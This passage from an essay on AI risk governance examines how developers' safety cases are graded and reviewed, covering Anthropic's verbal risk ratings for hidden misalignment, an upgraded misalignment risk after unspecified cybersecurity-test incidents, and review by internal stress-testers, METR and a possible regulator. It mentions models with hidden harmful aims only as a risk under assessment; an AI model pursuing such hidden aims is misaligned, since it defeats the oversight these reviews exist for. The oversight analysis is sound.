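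Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses finer verbal grades. It claims that severe, hidden misalignment (harmful aims) across many situations is "very unlikely". Of the four supporting arguments, two conclude that this is "unlikely" and two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Weaker arguments can jointly support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. For example, if the odds of hidden misalignment start out even and each argument cuts them to a quarter of their previous value, four independent arguments make the odds 256 to 1 against, or about 0.4%. If all four rely on the same assumption, the odds may be little better than 4 to 1 against, or 20%.

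Anthropic's overall risk rating has also changed. In April 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic said that incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. These new doubts changed the published assessment without stopping the release, but because the ratings aren't numerical, outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

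### Who should decide

The developer knows the most about its model but also has the most to gain from dismissing doubts. An internal challenge team has much of the same knowledge and did not write the safety case. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot report in this role and, like METR, endorsed its risk estimate while questioning some of the arguments. But such a team still works for the developer, so it may find it hard to recommend an expensive delay.

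An outside reviewer brings a different attitude. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

A reviewer's independence depends on the terms of the review. METR let Anthropic veto publication of METR's review of the February 2026 report. Anthropic also had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic vetoed neither review, but readers have to trust that the possibility didn't make the reviewers more cautious.

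In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether the removals mattered. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but unlike Anthropic, it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

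When outsiders only review a developer's report, the developer still chooses most of what it covers. METR wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) itself, assessing the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outsider who writes the assessment can include doubts that a company would have left out, but METR still needed the four companies to take part.

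METR can publish a disagreement, but it can't forbid a release, and its reviews of the reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 appeared when people were already using those models. A regulator could have the power to decide before release. Barrett and colleagues compare the criticism of a safety case to a trial, in which defence and prosecution each argue one side. A regulator could act as the judge, hearing the developer's case that the system is safe and a separate case that it is unsafe, made by people with no stake in the release. The developer could then no longer dismiss a serious doubt on its own authority. The other side would have to support its doubts with specific arguments and evidence, which would help keep speculation from blocking every release.

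This would need money, access to confidential information, and a judge who understands the evidence. Barrett and colleagues report that British regulators at a workshop complained of having too few technical experts, and that fewer than 1% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States go into government. A regulator would also have to decide in advance who must prove what. If the critics had to prove that the system would cause a disaster, they would be in the same position as Thiokol's engineers, who were expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

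The regulator would also need a limit on acceptable risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest defining an unacceptable risk as more than a stated probability of losing a stated sum of money or number of lives. The two sides might still disagree about the probability, but they would at least share a definition of unacceptable risk.
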